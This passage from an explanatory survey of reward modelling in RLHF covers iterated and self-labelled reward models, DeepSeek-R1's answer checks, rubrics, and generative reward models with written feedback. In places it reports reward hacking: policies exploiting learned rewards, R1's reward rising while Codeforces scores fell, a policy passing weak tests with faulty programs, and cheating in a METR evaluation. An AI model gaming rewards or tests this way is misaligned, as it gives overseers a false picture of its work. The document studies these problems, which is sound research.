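|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the judge's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2 percent result has limited practical meaning because this version consulted the simulated judge about all eight candidates before choosing. It used 4,000 judgements during selection, while ordinary retraining used 500 in total. Lookahead needed no extra judgements, but its advantage is small. Its win rate falls to 52.5 percent if each tie counts as half a win, and the result comes from one training run per method, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. The win rates compare the trained policies only with one another, so they don't show whether ordinary retraining made the model worse than it was at the start.

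The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. In a simulation with a small neural network, Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they examined. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with second derivatives, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

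### Why the two studies differ

The collapse is clearest in that small simulation, where a response is a list of ten numbers and true quality has a single peak. The ordinary loop moved toward the peak and then drifted away from it. This setup differs from the safest version of the four-round experiment in almost every way.

| | Wolf and colleagues, safest version | Gauthier and colleagues, small simulation |
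|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 |
| Reward model | New in each round | Updated from the previous round |
| Training data | All comparisons so far | Latest 50 samples |
| Policy | Restarts from the original | Continues from the latest |
| Result | Less overoptimization with each round | Policy drifts away from the peak |

Further tests by Gauthier and colleagues explain much of the disagreement. When the reward model kept training on the full history, the ordinary loop came close to the peak, but increasing the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units also largely eliminated the collapse. When a reward model can represent true quality accurately, correcting one error is less likely to introduce another.

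In the four-round experiment, pooling all the data also worked best, and larger proxy reward models did better. The worst version, which continued from the latest policy and trained each proxy on a sample of the data, got stuck much as the small simulation did. The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest, and both support keeping old comparisons and using a reward model with enough capacity.

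The effect of restarting the policy is harder to isolate. In the four-round experiment, proxies trained on only the latest comparisons still worked fairly well when the policy restarted, whereas the small simulation combined a short memory with a policy that never restarted. Neither study varied both choices in the other's set-up. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for staying near a fixed policy. It studies an online method without a separate reward model. The guarantee that this method's objective has a single peak holds only close to the starting policy, unless the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

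### What a round of labels costs

Each round of the four-round experiment needs 1,000 comparisons, so the whole run needs 4,000. The gold model supplied them at almost no cost. If a person took two minutes per comparison, a round would take about 33 hours of work. With three people judging each pair, a round would take 100 hours and all four would take 400. A full run of the experiment took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, not counting the gold model's scoring of the results.

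A thousand comparisons is also a small round by industrial standards, since InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts.

Retraining in rounds also takes longer. Developers can't collect the second round's labels until the first round's policy exists, so every round adds the time it takes to recruit raters, gather their judgements and check them. Pooling keeps old labels useful. But the gain from more comparisons shrinks quickly even when they are all collected at once, and in the four-round experiment there was little improvement after the third round.

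Updating the reward model continuously would require far more labels. In the small simulation, keeping the full history required 20,000 labelled samples, even though each response consisted of only ten numbers. Two projects from 2026 try to avoid needing so many labels by having the reward model label its own training data.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which updates the reward model after every policy update. The reward model receives both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the policy computes internally as it processes the text. A small attention module picks out useful information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation. These states count for little at first and gain weight as training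 goes on.

To reduce the computation needed for updates, R2M trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer. For each prompt, it treats the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest as the winner and loser of a comparison, and no person or outside judge confirms that the winner is better. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores within each group of responses.

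Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group. The table gives a Llama 3 8B policy's win rates, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with reference answers.

| Reward model during training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9 |
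| Fixed | 28.4 |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0 |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

Adding the new module with noise made results worse, which suggests that the hidden states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. However, the labels came from AI feedback, so the gain doesn't directly show better agreement with people.

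*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the policy's average score on each prompt. Responses that score above the prediction are labelled good and those below it bad, and training pushes the two groups further apart. Training leaves out responses close to the prediction at first and includes more of them later.

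With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy supplying the responses, SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six tests from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. Accuracy reached only 76.5 percent when the policy stayed fixed, so more than half of the gain came from a changing policy. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as R2M does, gave 76.1 percent, hardly more than no update. However, this test left out R2M's hidden states and its second loss term. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.3 percent with SAVE, compared with 51.7 percent with a fixed reward model.

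Wang and colleagues also tested R2M and found smaller gains than originally reported. With the same policy, R2M raised the win rate only from 51.7 to 52.0 percent. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, it raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.1 points but lowered the uncorrected rate by 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues used a smaller reward model and took their reference answers from a newer model, so the results aren't directly comparable.

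Neither method adds new human information during these updates. When a reward model uses its own ranking of two responses as the label, training on that pair widens the gap between their scores even if the ranking is wrong. For example, if the model wrongly scores a flattering answer above an honest correction, the update makes the error larger. Self-labelling can still raise accuracy if most of the confident rankings are right and what the model learns from them carries over to harder cases. The policy's hidden states may also contain knowledge that the reward model lacks. But neither source can reveal a human preference that both models have missed.

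The answer checks in PRIME and the human labels in iterated RLHF do add outside evidence with each update. Huang and colleagues' closest test of the value of additional labels was to train the reward model on UltraFeedback's existing comparisons before reinforcement learning. This gave a win rate of 30.5 percent, 4 points below R2M, but the responses in those comparisons came from models other than the policy. Neither team compared its method with a round of fresh human labels on the policy's own responses, so their results don't show how many labels self-training could save.

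## DeepSeek-R1: replacing the reward model with a check

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned mathematics, programming and logic from direct checks on its answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe leaving learned reward models out of this part of the training. Researchers call a reward based on such checks verifiable, because a program can compute it without predicting anyone's opinion. *Nature* published a version of the paper that September.

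### How the checks work

The first version, R1-Zero, started from the base model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. It had no supervised fine-tuning. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format.

For a mathematics problem, the policy must put its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the computer compiles the code and runs it on a set of tests. The policy receives the format reward for writing its reasoning between two markers that separate it from the answer. The content of the reasoning does not affect the reward.

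The policy generated 16 responses to each question, and GRPO compared them. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every credit is zero and the responses provide no training signal. A check is therefore useful only on questions that the policy gets right sometimes but not always.

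Training took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million responses, none of which a person had to judge. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. The responses also grew much longer, and the model checked or revised its work more often.

The KL penalty barely constrained the policy, because its weight was only 0.001 and the latest policy replaced the penalty's reference model every 400 steps. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on a learned reward overoptimized badly when training continued from the latest policy. R1-Zero's accuracy on new problems, however, rose along with its reward.

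### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

Guo and colleagues left out neural reward models, both those that score answers and those that score steps, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the models takes more computation and complicates the training process.

They also tried process reward models and report three problems:

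- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A policy trained against a learned PRM inevitably ends up exploiting it, and preventing this means retraining the PRM.

The DeepSeek-R1 team found process reward models (PRMs) good at ranking finished responses and helpful in guided search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They give no figures for their PRM experiments and caution that their failures don't rule PRMs out. Other experiments support their claim that a model in training learns to exploit a PRM, at least when the PRM is the only reward. The case against adding step scores to an answer check is weaker, since PRIME did better with both than with the check alone.

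Even with an exact reward, other factors limit what a policy can learn. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions, and it reached 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. Another model of the same size, trained to imitate examples generated with R1, reached 72.6 percent, so a model of this size could solve many more of the problems than reinforcement learning had taught it to. The difference probably comes from which solutions the first model happened to try, because a check can reward a good solution only after the policy has written it.

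### Where R1 still used reward models

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model had little training in writing or open questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and a later stage of reinforcement learning that combined answer checks with two reward models.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of winners and losers across the dataset so that the model would not learn to prefer long answers. During R1's training, this model scored only the final answer. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

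This stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference rewards applied only in the last 400. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 just before and after the stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the stage | R1 after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics (%) | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
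| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, open questions (win rate, %) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, open questions (%) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The largest gains were on open questions, where the learned rewards applied. But GPT-4 Turbo judged both tests of these questions, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness data using ArenaHard's prompt format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to produce answers that language-model judges rate highly. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, R1 never regained R1-Zero's score.

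DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because longer training on the preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern with a gold reward model, but here it showed up on an independent check, the Codeforces problems. According to Nature Asia, the authors conclude that future work should focus on improving the reward process.

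### Errors that remain in a check

A check doesn't predict human ratings, so it avoids the prediction error of a learned reward. Passing the check is still not the same as doing the task well. A reference answer can be wrong, a comparison can reject a correct answer in an unusual form, and a set of tests can miss a bug.

A pass-or-fail reward at least doesn't score a false pass above a correct answer. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, e^(1/β), so the ratio of correct answers to false passes stays as it was at the start. Here are two invented problems:

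| Share of the starting policy's responses | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and pass | 20% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, but pass | 2% | 1% |
| Fail | 78% | 98.9% |
| Share correct once nearly all responses pass | 91% | 9% |

After training, the policy earns almost full reward on both problems, but on the harder one most of its passing answers are wrong. False passes do the most damage on problems the policy rarely solves correctly. In real training, a trick learned on hard problems can also spread to problems the policy could have solved properly.

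DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. For some of its fine-tuning data, it needed tests for 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public. A language model wrote programs to generate candidate tests. The researchers discarded tests that gave wrong results on programs known to be correct, then selected tests that caught programs known to be faulty. But R1's training questions also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, which a random guess would answer correctly 12.5 to 25 percent of the time.

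Checks on final answers also ignore the reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare solutions to MATH problems with reference solutions, and report that right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. But the experts behind ProcessBench had found a wrong step in 18.8 percent of MATH solutions with right answers. The newer models in the 2026 study may reason better, or Gemini may miss errors that an expert would catch.

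Even an exact check can conflict with another goal. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek based a reward on the share of its words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent and left the mathematics score about the same, but slightly lowered the programming score.

Models do exploit weak checks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a policy that learned to pass two simple tests with programs that failed the full set. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. This was an evaluation, but training with a reward based on the same checks would have reinforced any undetected cheating.

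### Tasks without an answer to check

Most writing, advice and conversation has no reference answer. In an August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues list learned reward models, language models acting as judges, and rubrics as ways to reward such work. They stress that all of these scores are still proxies.

The survey covers research methods, so it doesn't establish which rewards the leading developers use in 2026. DeepSeek's account of R1 is detailed, but it describes training from January 2025. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, from the same year, lists several kinds of reward signal without giving their weights. These sources show that developers have combined checks with learned rewards, but not how much each contributes to the newest models.

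A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether a response meets each one, and the reward is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 2 for asking about medicines and 1 for plain language. A response that meets the first and last criteria scores 6/8, or 0.75. Each criterion is narrower than "Is this a good answer?", which should make the judge's task easier. But a rubric, like a set of tests, can fail by leaving something out. A response that meets all three criteria and then recommends a dangerous remedy scores 1.0 unless another criterion penalizes it.

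*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of judging principles matters. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote principles for each test item and then scored the responses. The researchers kept the principles that had led to the right verdict and gave them to two judges. The table gives the judges' accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from RewardBench.

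| Judge | No principles | Its own principles | Selected principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |

On a second test, about following precise instructions, selected principles raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the judges' own principles lowered it slightly. Good criteria clearly helped the weaker judge. However, selecting the principles required knowing the right verdicts, which a developer wouldn't have for new responses, and the experiment measured the judges' accuracy but didn't train a policy.

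*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses neither criteria nor preference labels. It rewards a response for being probable according to a second language model. With this reward, a Qwen policy of 0.5 billion parameters beat its untrained version in about 70 percent of comparisons by AI judges. But the trained policy still won 55.8 percent when the second model had random weights, so some of the improvement did not depend on what the second model had learned. Gorbett and Shirazi also describe their method as matching DPO, although it won only 44.0 percent of comparisons against a DPO model.

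### Reward models that write before scoring

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, so it can write an analysis first. Liu and colleagues built one, DeepSeek-GRM, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given a prompt and one or more responses, it writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10.

The researchers first fine-tuned the reward model on sampled judgements that agreed with known preferences, leaving out cases that it always got right. They then trained it with GRPO, using a simple check as the reward. When there are several responses, a judgement gets a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score, with no tie, to the response marked as best in the data, and −1 otherwise. The reward model is therefore also trained on a verifiable reward, but the check relies on preference labels, so any mistakes in them affect the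 reward.

An ordinary reward model gives the same number every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative one can write different principles on each attempt. DeepSeek-GRM makes k judgements, with the responses in a new random order each time, and adds up the scores:

final score of response i = S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_ik.

If three judgements score response A at 7, 8 and 8, and response B at 7, 6 and 8, A wins 23 to 21, although two of the judgements are ties. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate model to estimate whether a written judgement is correct, and used its estimates to guide the vote.

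They report that accuracy on reward model benchmarks rose as the number of judgements per item increased, up to 32. Taking more samples from the 27-billion-parameter model could also beat using a single larger model with up to 671 billion parameters. But summing judgements can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

These gains are in benchmark accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. Rankings also vary between benchmarks. Of nine public models that Liu and colleagues list, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model had the highest score on RewardBench, 94.1, but the lowest average over four benchmarks, 66.9. The computation required is another obstacle, since a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 32 judgements for each group of 16 responses, would need more than 10 million written judgements.

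Rahman and colleagues' PRM was a better reward for training when it explained its verdicts, which is some evidence that having the reward model write an analysis helps the trained policy. But that result comes from mathematics and doesn't show what additional judgements would add.

### Learning from written human feedback

The preference labels used to train a generative reward model can check its verdict but not the reasoning behind it. When the model compares two responses, it has only two possible verdicts, so it can pick the right one for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues measured this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its analysis was flawed in 26 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A language model decided which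 analyses were flawed by comparing them with the human explanations, so a valid point that the human had not made could count against the model being tested.

Their remedy is to reward the analysis as well as the verdict:

reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong, 1 if only the verdict is right, and 1 + λ if the main arguments also match the human critique,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and an unreadable output earns −1. Most preference datasets have no written critiques. For those, a second model learns from HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus, and the researchers keep retraining it as the reward model's analyses change.

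The resulting 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 percent for one trained the same way on verdicts alone. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8, but its seven individual scores average 63.4.) Training with written feedback took about 26 percent longer per step.

The difference was larger when the reward models chose among a policy's programs. The policy solved 77.1 percent of a set of programming problems by itself. As the number of candidate programs rose from two to eight, the share of problems solved fell steadily from 76.3 to 75.0 percent with the model trained on verdicts alone, but rose from 77.0 to 86.0 percent with the model trained with written feedback.

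Wang and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, one against each reward model. Four AI judges compared the copies' answers to open-ended prompts. On average, the copy trained with the written-feedback model won 52.3 percent of comparisons and lost 39.4 percent. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the result. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to under 6 with Kimi K2.5.

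This is direct evidence that better supervision of the analysis can improve a trained policy, but no people judged the answers, and 100 steps may be too few for overoptimization to appear. The experiment also did not include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. That would have been a harder comparison, because the best ordinary reward model of about the same size averaged 68.7 percent on the seven benchmarks, 5 points above the reward model trained on written feedback.
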